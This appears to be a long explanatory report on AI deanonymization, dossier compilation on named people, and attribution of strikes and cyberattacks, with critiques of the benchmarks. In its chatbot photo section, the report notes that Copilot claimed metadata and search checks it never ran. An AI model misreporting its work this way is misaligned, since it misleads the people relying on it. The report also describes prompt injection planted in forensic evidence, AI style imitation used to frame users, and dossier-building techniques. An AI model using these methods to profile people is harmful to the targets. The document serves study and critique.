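| Kind of text | Original | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished peer reviews by six researchers | 41% | 16% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| Published peer reviews | 21% | 15% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% |
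| Papers | 35% | 31% |

Style seems to matter a great deal for the unpublished reviews and very little for papers, where the subject alone often narrows the possible authors to a few people. The rewriting may have removed some revealing details, so these drops probably overstate the role of style. Nobody has tested how much identification depends on style for the ICML reviews, the largest and most striking set, because the study's ethics approval did not cover the extra experiments.

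The models' explanations don't settle the matter either, because Piper found that they were often nonsense. For example, ChatGPT said her college essay was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complex policy for a living.

### Changes of genre, imitation and AI rewriting

People write differently on different sites and in different genres. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, found that the best methods of the time did worse when the known and disputed texts came from different kinds of site. Better training reduces this problem. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) compared reviews, forum posts and stories, and found that a model trained on a mixture of genres did better on every cross-genre pairing than models trained on that pairing alone. It is still harder to compare a newspaper letter with a rowing post than to compare two rowing posts.

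Imitation is harder to deal with. Friends pick up each other's writing habits without meaning to, which may be why Claude confused members of Piper's chat group. Someone can also copy a style on purpose. The University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns authors voice even experts prefer it* puts the average cost of training an AI to write like a particular author at $81, and reports that expert readers often preferred its imitation. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users from their usernames alone. For 45% of the 166 users whom it knew well and had identified from real comments, it mistook at least one imitation for the real person's writing. Anyone who wanted to frame one of these users could keep generating comments until the model gave the user's name.

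Rewriting a text with AI only partly hides its author, as the table shows, and it protects well-known writers least. Opus identified who wrote 32 of the 34 stories by the writers it knew best, and still identified 27 or 28 after AI rewriting. Having an AI write the whole text may hide the author better. Fable named only 3.5% of reviewers whose reviews Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, had labelled as AI-written, though those reviewers may have been less recognisable to begin with. Narayanan reported in 2012 that changing one's style by hand was enough to defeat the program, but this may no longer work.

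### What a public accusation would need

Suppose the hospital's manager compares the letter with emails from all 40 employees to find out whether one of them wrote it. At AuthBench's error rate of 7.6%, the letter would match about three employees who didn't write it. Even if the author is known to be one of the 40, a match with Ilse would be right only about one time in four. The author could also be a neighbour of the breeder rather than an employee.

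Fable's confident answers are more reliable than that, but still not reliable enough to justify an accusation. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, so about one name in eight was wrong. Desai and colleagues also report that 0.3% of all its answers, including the many unsure ones, named the wrong person with a confidence of at least 80%. Only a quarter of all answers had a confidence of 25% or more, so at most a quarter had 80% or more. The error rate among those must therefore be at least 1.2%, and could be several times higher.

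Before treating a style match as evidence, an investigator should test the method on texts of the same kind and length by people from the same workplace or circle of friends, including some cases where the true author is not among the candidates. Whoever judges the results should not know who the suspect is. Repeating the test with revealing details removed from the anonymous text would also help show whether the match depends on them.

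Even a method that passes should only produce a lead. A public accusation can lead to someone losing their job, so it should rest on evidence from outside the text that would be convincing without the style match, such as a saved draft, login records or an admission.

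## Compiling a dossier on a named person

Anyone who links Ilse's forum account to her professional page, or recognises her writing, learns her name. Someone compiling a dossier already has her name and wants to find out more about her. This is usually true of a landlord, an employer or an angry former partner, and a pseudonym protects Ilse from them only if nobody connects it to her.

Deanonymization ends with a single match between an account and a person, but a dossier requires many smaller matches because the compiler has to decide whether each page is about the target or someone else with the same name. A dossier also has no single correct answer to score it against. Its quality depends on how many true and false facts it contains and how much damage either kind could do.

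In one case in *Profiling for Pennies*, an AI platform was given little more than a name and returned the person's nationality, career and professional contacts. It also returned partial email addresses and phone numbers, and locations it had inferred from workplace and publication data. Most of that could appear on a CV, but more recent agents also look for relatives, partners and home addresses.

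### Searching, sorting out namesakes and checking

*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes an agent built for a harmless purpose, compiling dossiers on scholars and the effects of their research. For up to 25 turns, the agent alternates between planning what to look for next and searching, using the web and five research databases. It then assembles the dossier from the record of its searches. A separate critique step flags gaps, duplicates, contradictions and weak sources.

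Suppose the dog breeder knows Ilse's full name and that she works at an animal hospital, and gives both facts to an agent with this kind of loop (the details are invented). The first search finds her professional page, the regatta results and a notice about a bankrupt catering firm whose owner shares her name. The professional page matches the known job. The regatta page gives an age group that fits the date of her diploma, so the agent keeps it. The caterer ran a business in another city while Ilse was in full-time training, so the agent sets that notice aside. Next it looks up her rowing partner, whose public photos include one of Ilse with her brother. The brother's page names the town where they grew up, and a school newsletter from that town lists them both.

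The early decisions matter most. If the agent had mistaken the caterer for Ilse, it would have gone on to find the caterer's husband, house and creditors, and these findings would have agreed with one another because they all concerned the same wrong person. Agreement between sources is therefore good evidence only if at least one of them also fits something already known about the target. The evaluation of the scholar agent tested the choice of profile separately, since one wrong profile affects every publication, grant and summary that follows.

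That evaluation also shows why nobody can say how complete a dossier is. People and the agent searched for the same scholars' profile pages, and the researchers checked and pooled all the results. They then measured each searcher's recall against that pool, so a page that every search missed did not lower anyone's recall.

### Facts that nobody had published

Paleka and colleagues built an agent to write dossiers on consenting volunteers, and some of its most striking findings were not written on any page. One was the address of a volunteer's family, whose email domain combined their street's initials with the house number. To give an invented example, a family at 14 Mill Lane might use "ml14". That could match many addresses in a country, but a village may have only one street with those initials. The volunteer believed the address was not recorded anywhere online and wrote that the agent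 "must have puzzled it out by itself".

In another dossier, the agent found that the volunteer's previous relationship lasted from 2017 to 2019 and wrote that the current one might go back to 2017. The volunteer confirmed that the overlap revealed an infidelity they had "thought was well hidden". This inference was weaker than the one about the address because it depended on a start date that the agent had hedged. Two people can know each other for years before they become a couple, so a stranger reading the dossier could not tell whether the relationships had overlapped.

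The agent also found information through relatives, whose posts a person can't delete. It connected one woman to her father, a colonel, although neither had ever mentioned the other publicly. It also found that another volunteer's father had disappeared years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know.

The agent sometimes guessed likely subdomains (the part of a web address before the main name) to find sites that a search engine might not list. According to a news report on the study, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), the agent could also use commercial databases, including services that search leaked data. It had no access to closed government or company systems. An agent limited to ordinary web pages would probably find less.

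Finding someone's home from their posts is also much harder than the email example suggests. Anthropic gave six models a week of old Twitter posts from each of 1,697 people and a restricted search tool, and asked where each person lived. At least one model reliably came within 1 km for 135 people, or 8%. Of those, 95 had revealed the place by naming a dormitory, venue or street. Another 17 had revealed it through clues such as slang, local radio and sports teams, and Anthropic thinks the other 23 were mostly lucky guesses. The best model's median error was 20 km, compared with 727 km for always answering New York.

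One of these users had posted a memorial to a grandmother that included her surname. Two models searched surname or genealogy records for it and found the family's metropolitan area, but their answers were 87 to 95 km from the user's home. The search was sensible, but a grandchild may not live where the family does. Anthropic suspects that the models would do better with unrestricted search and several rounds of dossier building, which is roughly what Paleka and colleagues' agent had.

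### Eighty-eight questions about seven people

To compare the agent with professionals, Paleka and colleagues hired three private investigators, who charged $72 an hour on average. The investigators and the agent had to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers' families, relationships, homes and other personal details. The investigators could use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services, and spent about four hours on each investigation.

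| | Average cost per investigation | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | about 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

There were between 12 and 13 questions per volunteer, so a correct answer cost about $41 from an investigator and $2.30 from the agent on its smaller budget. With the larger budget, the agent gave roughly three more correct answers per volunteer, at nearly $19 each. The agent's cost per correct answer therefore rose steeply once it had answered the easier questions, but the extra answers still cost less than half the investigators' average.

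The test compared an agent working alone with professional investigators who were allowed to use AI tools, which makes the agent's result more impressive.

The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators did, though the investigators might have answered some of them with more than four hours per person.

The effective sample is smaller than 88 questions, because questions about the same person tend to be answered or missed together. A single source, such as a talkative sister, can supply the answers to half a dozen of them. The gap between 55% and 78% is about 20 questions, which could in principle come from two of the seven volunteers. Three investigators are also too few to represent a whole profession, and a different three might have scored well above or below 55%.

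The investigators also had to work entirely online. Antipov notes that they could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some records that exist only offline. In an ordinary case, an investigator might learn from a neighbour in two minutes whether Ilse lives alone. The test therefore shows only that an agent can match investigators at online research.

### Eighty-nine people read their own files

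In the larger part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photos, cost about $100 to produce, and would take about 50 minutes to read.

The volunteers rated the accuracy of their dossiers 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% said at least one finding surprised them or seemed very hard to discover, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work, though 12% doubted that a person could do it at all.

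Thirty hours at the investigators' average rate would cost $2,160, about 22 times the price of a dossier. That is close to the 18-fold difference in the test with investigators, but it is weaker evidence because the volunteers were not investigators, and it is hard to judge how difficult it would be to find something you already know.

Of the volunteers, 27% thought that the information could seriously harm them or people close to them. The Chinese technology site ifanr (2026) reports in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* that 42% of participants thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, while 14% thought they should usually help. Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to test for this kind of misuse before releasing a model. They have not published the details of their agent.

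It is unclear how well these results apply to other people. More than a third of the volunteers did not finish the review, and those who did may have had the more interesting dossiers. The examples include a family with its own email domain and people who had published code or academic papers, who all leave more traces than most people. But people with a serious secret are less likely to volunteer. A random sample might therefore produce thinner dossiers on average and a few far more damaging ones.

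Ilse's dossier would probably be thin. It might also be less reliable, because an agent with only a few facts about someone has less evidence for ruling out other people with the same name.

### Errors in a mostly true report

Almost all the volunteers (97%) found at least one error in their dossier. This is consistent with an accuracy rating of 8.2, because long reports contain so many claims that even a low error rate produces mistakes in nearly all of them. A closer check of the dossiers on 20 volunteers found that about 3% of claims were false and about another 2% could not be settled.

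If errors are independent, a dossier with 100 claims has a 95% chance of containing at least one false claim, and one with 115 claims has a 97% chance. A report of 12,800 words probably contains more than 115 claims, so some of the volunteers who found no error may have missed one.

Many of the errors were harmless. In one dossier, the agent found a Facebook account that a family had made for its cat and identified the cat as the volunteer's sister. But in another, it wrongly accused the volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could ruin a career. According to ifanr, 13% of the false statements assessed could cause serious harm. If that share also holds for the 3% of claims that were false in the closer check, about one claim in 250 is false and could cause serious harm, so a long dossier could easily contain one.

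Such a claim is persuasive because the text around it is true. Suppose the breeder checks ten claims in Ilse's dossier. If 3% of claims are wrong, there is a 74% chance that all ten are correct, in which case the breeder will reasonably conclude that the dossier is reliable. But the easiest claims to check are the ones the agent copied from a page, such as her employer or her race results. A claim that it inferred, such as who she was seeing in 2017, may have no page to check it against, so the breeder ends up trusting it because the copied facts were right.

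An agent with a low average error rate can still be wrong much more often about the claims that matter most. Suppose an agent writes dossiers on 1,000 people, of whom 20 have had an affair that left traces online (these numbers are made up). The agent finds ten of the affairs, but it also misreads dates and wrongly reports affairs for 1% of the other 980 people, or about ten people. About half of its accusations are false, although it is right about whether someone had an affair for about 98% of the people.

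In the study, the subjects themselves caught these errors, immediately recognizing, for example, that the listed sister was a cat. Outside a study, the subject usually never sees the dossier. A landlord who reads that Ilse went bankrupt will rent to someone else, and she won't find out why. Anyone who means to act on a damaging claim should at least trace it to its source and give the subject a chance to respond.

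### A fictional girlfriend

A person could try to mislead an agent by adding false clues instead of removing information. Paleka and colleagues tried this with one volunteer, who planted clues that were easy to reverse. He thanked a fictional girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed his birth year and home town on social media, and slightly altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn.

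The changes didn't work. The agent compared the clues with other sources, and the finished dossier described the changes as deliberate light obfuscation. Only the detail about the girlfriend had any effect. It made the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking, or about $5 if the dossier cost the usual $100.

One trial is weak evidence of how well a more determined person would do. These decoys were mild, and the older, accurate information about him was presumably still online. A reader is unlikely to believe a false birth year on one site when several others give the true one, and some of those pages belong to schools, employers or relatives, who would have to lie too. Planting decoys could even do harm, since a reader may wonder why the person is hiding something.

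### Anthropic's simulated protest movements

In the experiment that Anthropic published in September 2026, some of the targets were also careful about what they revealed, but all of them were fictional. A model had generated posts for several platforms, including WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram, by people in two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. The models under test had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and sort the people into those of interest to an intelligence agency, their close associates, and bystanders. An agency might do this to choose whom to compile a dossier on.

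There were 200 tasks: 68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard. The difficulty depended on factors such as the number of accounts and how little evidence connected them. Anthropic scored both parts by F1, here the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with 80% precision and 50% recall scores 0.62, less than the average of 0.65, because the formula gives more weight to the lower figure. A perfect score was probably impossible because some of the generated accounts did not contain enough evidence to link them, so Anthropic compared the models with an estimated maximum.

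Mythos Preview came closest to that maximum at all three levels of difficulty. The open-weight model Kimi K3 did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, which had more irrelevant material and people who were better at covering their tracks. Caution therefore seems to give some protection against weaker models, though the test can't separate its effect from that of the extra irrelevant material. The models scored closer together when sorting people into categories. Mythos Preview was again the best and Sonnet 5 the worst, with K3 about level with Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

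The median length of the 200 tasks was about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates that an analyst would need about 2.5 hours just to read that many words, and far longer to analyse them. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes on average to deliver a complete assessment.

The speed probably carries over to real posts better than the scores do. Anthropic says that the generated text was repetitive and unnatural, and treats the results as a rough comparison between models rather than a measure of real-world performance. The artificial text could raise scores by repeating phrases across one person's accounts, which makes them easier to link, or lower scores by repeating phrases across everyone's accounts, which removes the small differences that tell real people apart.

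## Working out who was responsible for an incident

Attribution starts with an event and tries to identify the person, group or government responsible, whereas a dossier starts with a name and collects facts about that person. Suppose the breeder outside Ilse's city wakes to find the kennels open and the dogs gone. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a van at 3:10 in the morning, and someone has cut the padlock with bolt cutters. Even if both facts are certain, they don't show who cut the padlock or whether somebody else sent that person.

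### Five steps

An investigator has to establish what happened, where and when it happened, what weapon or tool was used, who used it, and who gave the orders, and each step needs different evidence.

| Step | After a missile strike | After a network intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Damage, video, witnesses | Alerts, altered files, stolen data |
| Where and when | Landmarks, satellite images | Logs of the computers entered |
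| With what | Fragments, the missile's shape | Malicious code, the servers it contacts |
| By whose hand | Who has that missile, and a launcher in range | An online handle traced to a person |
| On whose orders | Orders, intercepted messages, testimony | An employer, intercepted messages, payments |

The answer at one step narrows the possible answers at the next but rarely determines which is right, and the risk of a mistake grows with each step. An investigator who gets each of five steps right 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones were right, gets all five right only 59% of the time.

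### A missile strike on a school

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 100 children. President Trump blamed Iran. A video of a missile hitting a building then appeared. Frankel (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, describes how the agency worked out that someone had filmed the video from a site next to the school. A flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles in the video were consistent with satellite images.

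That established the location, but smoke was already rising around the school when the missile hit, so the missile in the video may not be the one that killed the children.

Trevor Ball, a researcher at Bellingcat, identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was known to have in this war. According to Newsday (2026), the US military had acknowledged using Tomahawks and had released a photo of a warship firing one that day. The ship belonged to a carrier group within range of the school.

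In this case, the weapon pointed to its user because only one side was known to have it, but often a weapon doesn't show who used it. GIJN describes an Amnesty International investigation that used bomb fragments to identify Chinese-made guided munitions in Sudan, which shows who made the weapons but not who fired them.

Even if an American missile hit the school, the video can't show why. DW's *Evidence points to US role in deadly Iran school attack* (2026) reports the New York Times's assessment that the likely cause was a Tomahawk aimed at a nearby naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A US military inquiry reportedly also found that a misguided American strike was to blame. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that the military missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that its systems didn't exchange information.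 The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, although the military's targeting software can suggest targets.

Even the military may not always know whether it used AI in a strike. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US spokesperson, answering questions about a different strike, said the military had "no way of knowing" for specific airstrikes. If nobody recorded whether AI was used, investigators can't find out from physical evidence at the site.

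### A network intrusion

Hackers can be harder to locate than a missile launcher, because the computers they attack from may be nowhere near them. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) discusses the spyware Careto, whose control servers were in countries as far apart as Malaysia and the Czech Republic. Its code contained Spanish slang and came from machines set to Spanish. The servers' locations showed only where the attack had passed through. The slang was a better clue to who wrote the software, but it fitted many countries, and a careful impostor could have planted it.

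In one of their cases, from 2014, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike came close to tracing a series of coordinated breaches to an organisation. The researcher noticed the same online handle across the breaches, and registration records connected it to a man's name. His online photo album had a folder called "office", with pictures of military hats and buildings. The researcher used them to find the exact building in Shanghai, which was the headquarters of a unit of the Chinese army.

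This is deanonymization followed by geolocation, both of which AI can now do for some targets. Rid and Buchanan find the evidence convincing, though staff at two other security firms were more sceptical of such research. Rid and Buchanan also warn that a link to one person may not be enough on its own. Somebody else might have used the handle, or a soldier might have broken into computers without orders. Other clues can help show whether the hacking was official. When American prosecutors indicted five Chinese officers, they noted that the hackers' software stopped checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time, which suggests that hacking was their job.

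### How investigators weigh the evidence

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three layers. The technical layer covers how the intruders got in, the operational layer covers the attack's overall design and the kind of attacker it would take, and the strategic layer covers who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually increases from the technical layer to the strategic one, since malicious code rarely reveals a motive. A report can therefore analyze the code rigorously and still offer little more than a guess about which government was responsible.

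Investigators reduce this uncertainty by adding different kinds of sources. In 1998 American officials discovered that someone had been stealing files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. The digital traces were not enough to identify the thieves. Military intelligence added intercepted communications and human informants, and checked old overhead images of suspect buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. Together these sources pointed to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An AI agent restricted to public material would not have had this intelligence, however well it reasoned.

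The sources also have to be independent. Human Rights Watch, the New York Times, CNN and the BBC all found that the evidence from Minab pointed to the United States. But to the extent that they analysed the same video, they were checking one piece of evidence several times rather than adding more.

The missile fragments were separate evidence. Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* (2026) explains that the New York Times compared photos of the fragments with its archive of weapon remnants. A motor part and a circuit board matched Tomahawk remains photographed in Yemen. This is good evidence that the fragments came from a Tomahawk, but showing that they came from the school requires a chain of custody, a record of who has held the evidence since it left the scene. Iran took the photos, had an interest in blaming the United States, and could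 have picked up real Tomahawk parts elsewhere.

It also helps to test each piece of evidence against every plausible explanation, not only the favourite. American footage of Tomahawk launches that day fits an American strike, but Q Radio's *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike* points out that it doesn't show any of those missiles hitting the school. The missile's shape distinguishes better between the explanations. The weapons specialist Jenzen-Jones said it was clearly not an Iranian Soumar, and that Israel is not known to have Tomahawks. When PolitiFact asked the White House for evidence against Iran, a spokesperson cited Trump's statement that other countries, including Iran, have Tomahawks. An Iranian Tomahawk would explain the video, but this explanation would need evidence that Iran had one.

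Investigators are often tempted to fill in the last step from what they already believe. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who trace a cyberattack to a few Shia activists inside the country. The officials might assume that Iran gave the orders, even though they have no evidence linking the activists to Iran. To catch such unsupported assumptions, senior officials should question the analysts and ask for other explanations, and when the stakes are high a separate team can repeat the whole analysis. Investigators should also say in their final statement how sure they are, as the New York Times did with "likely".

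### Chatbots and ten news photos

The most basic steps of attribution are much like a fact-checker's work on a photo. In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots on that work, in the study that included the Valencia flood photo. The center gave them ten pictures by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, who took it, and where and when. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a fact-checker could have found the answers reasonably quickly with a reverse image search.

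Only 14 of 280 answers, or 5%, had the place, date and photographer all correct. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct. The chatbots were right most often about the place, less often about the date and least often about the photographer, partly because an early error tended to cause errors in later steps. Grok's mistake about Valencia, for example, began with a shirt in the picture that read "Venice Beach".

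Another mistake would have mattered more in an attribution, because it made a natural disaster look like an attack that someone had carried out. One version of ChatGPT searched for a photo by describing it in words, as a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling. It concluded that the photo showed the shelling of a Ukrainian city, but the damage came from an earthquake in Morocco.

Some chatbots also made up checks they said they had run. Microsoft's Copilot claimed to have used metadata and several search tools to confirm that a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar showed a cathedral in Moscow, but the file had no such metadata. All of these models are now old. GPT-5 led partly because it occasionally ran what looked like a reverse image search, so an agent that always ran one might score far higher.

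### Naming the group behind an attack

Security firms give names to groups of hackers whose intrusions are similar. In several tests, a language model reads about an attack and tries to name the group responsible, which researchers call the threat actor.

*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) used 50 reports by security firms, with the names of the groups responsible and their campaigns replaced by placeholders. ChatGPT-4 and the open model Llama 3 70B each named the right group for 52% of the reports. Including answers that the researchers judged plausible raised ChatGPT-4's score to 86%.

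A plausible answer can still accuse the wrong group. Given a report about MuddyWater, an Iranian group, ChatGPT-4 named a different Iranian group, and the researchers accepted this as plausible. Given a report about a Chinese group, it named a Russian one, giving as one reason that the Russian group had been active since 2012. That counted as a clear error, and in a real case it could have started a diplomatic dispute with the wrong country.

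The follow-up test, *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025), seems harder. It used GPT-5 to rewrite published reports as lists of what the attackers did, calling them only "they", and people then removed any remaining giveaways. On 100 of these profiles, GPT-5 named the right group 39% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 31%, while the open models scored between 15% and 26%. With web search, GPT-5 scored 63%.

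Specialised training may also help. On its own attribution data, *CyLens* (2025) reports scores of about 40% for ChatGPT-4o and 80% to 84% for two much smaller models that its developers built for security work. But at least one of the test's expected answers is odd, because it gives Mirai as the threat actor. Mirai is a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, so naming it identifies the tool but not who was using it.

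*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models 412 articles about attacks and asked them to describe the attackers, not just name them, and separately to describe the root cause. The researchers adjusted a language model until it agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time, then used it to score the answers from 1 to 5. For accuracy, o3-mini scored 3.7 on the attackers and 4.6 on the root cause, while GPT-4o scored 1.5 and 3.5. Both models were better at explaining how an attack worked than who was behind it, the same pattern Rid and Buchanan describe in human investigations.

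None of these tests used models from late 2026, which may well do better. However, good scores on security quizzes can't replace tests like these. GPT-4o scored 91% on a multiple-choice test cited by Palmieri and colleagues, on which human experts averaged 72%, but it did badly when Chen and colleagues asked it to describe attackers.

### What a correct name proves

A model that names the right group has matched a description of the attack to something it knows or can find. This is much easier than starting from server logs, because the people who wrote the description had already investigated the attack, decided who did it and chosen which details to report.

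The model may also have memorised the report. On CTIBench, ChatGPT-4 named the correct group for 18 of 31 reports (58%) from before the end of its training data and 8 of 19 later ones (42%). Memorisation could explain this gap, but with so few reports it could easily be chance. Gemini 1.5 named more groups correctly on the newer reports.

Web search makes the problem worse. The sample profile in AthenaBench leaves out the group's name but keeps the names of three malware families and a reference to technical details of the campaigns published by Google. An agent can search for those names and find Google's conclusion. Alam and colleagues reworded the reports to make that harder, but some of GPT-5's gain of 24 percentage points probably came from finding published answers. Looking up earlier findings is useful, and analysts do it all the time, but it can't produce the first attribution of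 a new attack.

The answer key records what a security firm concluded, so if the firm was wrong, a model gets credit for repeating the error. Firms also use different names for the same hackers, and a marker who didn't know this would mark correct answers wrong. *CTIConnect* (2025) gives the example of a group known as APT29, Cozy Bear and Nobelium. Every CTIBench report concerns a group that a firm had already named, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would recognise a new attacker or wrongly blame a known group.

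### Shared tools and planted clues

Suppose a piece of software turns up in 60% of one group's intrusions and 2% of everybody else's. Finding it in an intrusion multiplies the odds that the group was responsible by 30. If other hackers start using the software and the 2% rises to 20%, finding it only triples the odds.

Rid and Buchanan mention suppliers that provide the same software to several groups of hackers, in which case shared code may lead only to the supplier. Shared code is better evidence when it is rare. Researchers were reasonably certain that the makers of Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had also written another program called Duqu, because the two shared important parts that were not widely available.

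Attackers can also plant clues. Working hours and language settings are easy to fake, yet investigators widely use both to support their conclusions. AI could make broader imitation easy. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents imitate five well-known state-backed groups in simulated networks. In the ten runs where the agents broke in, 55% to 80% of their techniques, depending on the group, appeared in the official public profile of the group they were imitating. They also all began in the same way, whichever group they were imitating, so attackers who use the same AI may resemble each other without trying.

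The paper's subtitle overstates the case by referring to the "collapse" of attribution based on hackers' techniques. Many techniques appear in several groups' profiles, so a match of 55% might not fool an analyst. Unlike the real groups, the agents never used custom malware or got in through a deceptive email. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops AI for cyberattack and defence and has an interest in making the threat look large. Their results do weaken one kind of evidence, but the 1998 investigators would still have had informants and intercepted calls.

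A further weakness is that a model reading the evidence may follow text in it as an instruction, where a human examiner would read it as a claim. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) examines this risk, using text that a suspect plants in files the police may later seize. A person reviewing the result may not notice the planted text, because the model may have read thousands of files that the reviewer never opened. The demonstrations used models run on local computers, so they don't show how often the leading commercial ones would follow such instructions. The one defence tested, giving the model access to the content of images, stopped one of the attacks for one of two models.

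Planted evidence can mislead a model even if it contains no instructions. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) introduces a test in which researchers give a model a distorted version of a true news story, along with fabricated evidence for it, and measure how far the model's beliefs shift. An attacker trying to frame someone would similarly supply a false account and fabricated evidence for it.

### AI in real investigations

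There seems to be no well-documented case from 2026 in which AI helped establish who carried out a particular strike or cyberattack. In the Minab case, published accounts credit journalists with locating the video, Ball with identifying the missile and the New York Times with matching the fragments. Some of them may have used AI tools without mentioning it, and intelligence agencies would have even less reason to disclose such use.

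Chen and colleagues, many of whom work at Microsoft, describe the closest documented example, an agent that the company's threat analysts use in their routine work. It starts from an article about an attack, searches for related material, discards what is irrelevant and drafts a report with citations. It also checks technical details against outside databases, and analysts correct the draft and suggest further lines of inquiry. The checks are necessary because one model in their tests mistook a commit ID, which labels a saved change to a program's code, for the fingerprint of a malicious file. The agent saves analysts time, but the article it starts from may already name the culprit.

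No end-to-end test of incident attribution exists. Such a test would give a model the raw evidence, let it work through all five steps, and score both the culprit it named and its confidence. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that AthenaBench doesn't capture the whole process. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), which reviews tests like AthenaBench from the viewpoint of the police, objects that the attack scenarios in another AthenaBench task are mostly AI-written and too technical for first responders. In the 74 studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed, researchers paid much less attention to verifying findings than to collecting and analysing them. They also never tested agents against anyone trying to deceive them, as real culprits often do.

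One obstacle is finding incidents where the culprit is known. A confession or a detailed official finding would establish this, but governments rarely provide either. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) reports that five months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its inquiry's findings.

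## Designing a fair test of these abilities

Attribution is hard to test because few incidents have a confirmed culprit. Tests of identifying people have a worse problem, because checking an answer can do harm. Suppose a researcher tests whether an agent can unmask careful people by giving it Ilse's rowing account, and the agent gives a woman's name. To mark that answer, the researcher has to know who owns the account, and Ilse may be the only person who does. If the agent was right, asking the woman it named would show Ilse that a stranger had unmasked her. If it was wrong, asking would involve a second person.

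Lermen and colleagues avoided this by not testing on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts. Researchers who do use such material can often only count the answers they find convincing. Ko and colleagues, for example, report ten identifications from the AOL search histories but no success rate, because nobody knows how many of the 40 people had left enough clues. To measure a success rate, researchers need cases where they already know the answer.

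### Where known answers come from

The usual substitute is an account whose owner has publicly linked it to their real name, as in the Hacker News tests. The result depends on what researchers remove besides the link. Lermen and colleagues deleted any detail that would lead straight to the owner if searched for online. They removed personal web addresses, but the name of a local café could stay, because searching for it finds the café and not its customers. That rule would remove Ilse's handle but keep her animal hospital, which a truly cautious person might never have mentioned.

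When researchers instead split one person's history in two, how they choose people affects the result. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories by date, using only users with at least 200 comments over at least three years, so the result is weak evidence about someone who posts twice a year. In the film test, the researchers included only people who had mentioned at least one film in both places, since a method that uses only films could not link anyone else. The 8.5% recall is therefore a share of the people the method could have linked, and it would be lower as a share of all users.

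Unlike either of these groups, consenting volunteers can confirm an account they have never linked to their name. According to ifanr, the agent that Paleka and colleagues built found an anonymous social media account that one volunteer had used for years. This method comes closest to testing a real pseudonymous user without exposing anyone against their will, but recruiting volunteers is slow.

Synthetic people avoid the consent problem. *ProfileFoundry* (2026) supplies 100,000 of them, with households, employers and finances. It compares the set with public statistics and screens it for leaked data and chance collisions. It sensibly treats statistical fit as separate evidence from usefulness in a test. Synthetic people can test reasoning over supplied records but not a search of the live web, because an invented Ilse has no school newsletter or brother with public photos unless someone creates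 those too. The invented tables that Ko and colleagues used also contain no near-duplicates, such as a second veterinary nurse who rows.

To test geolocation, researchers can use unpublished photos. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues tested nine models on photos that they and people they knew had taken, mostly in Europe (*Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*). The best score for "exact" location was 66%, though naming the right city could count as exact.

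That test's scores may also cover fewer than the 100 photos the paper describes. Of the 108 percentages in its results, 105 are exactly what a count out of 41 would give after rounding, and the other three are within a point. If the scores cover only 41 photos, 66% means 27 of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 78%.

| Source of known answers | Realism | Main bias | Largest set described here | Ethics |
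|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-linked accounts | Real posts on two real sites | Owners who may never have cared about anonymity | 987 people | Owners did not agree to the test |
| One history split in two | Real posts, artificial split | Halves that are unusually alike, often from heavy posters | 15,000 people | Owners did not agree to the test |
| Volunteers | Real lives, including unpublished facts | People willing to let others investigate them | About 140 people | Targets agree, but their relatives may not |
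| Synthetic people | Low, especially for web searches | Only the patterns that the designers put in | 100,000 people | Little risk |
| Unpublished photos | Real photos | The travels of the researchers' circle | 100 photos | Little risk if nobody is recognisable |

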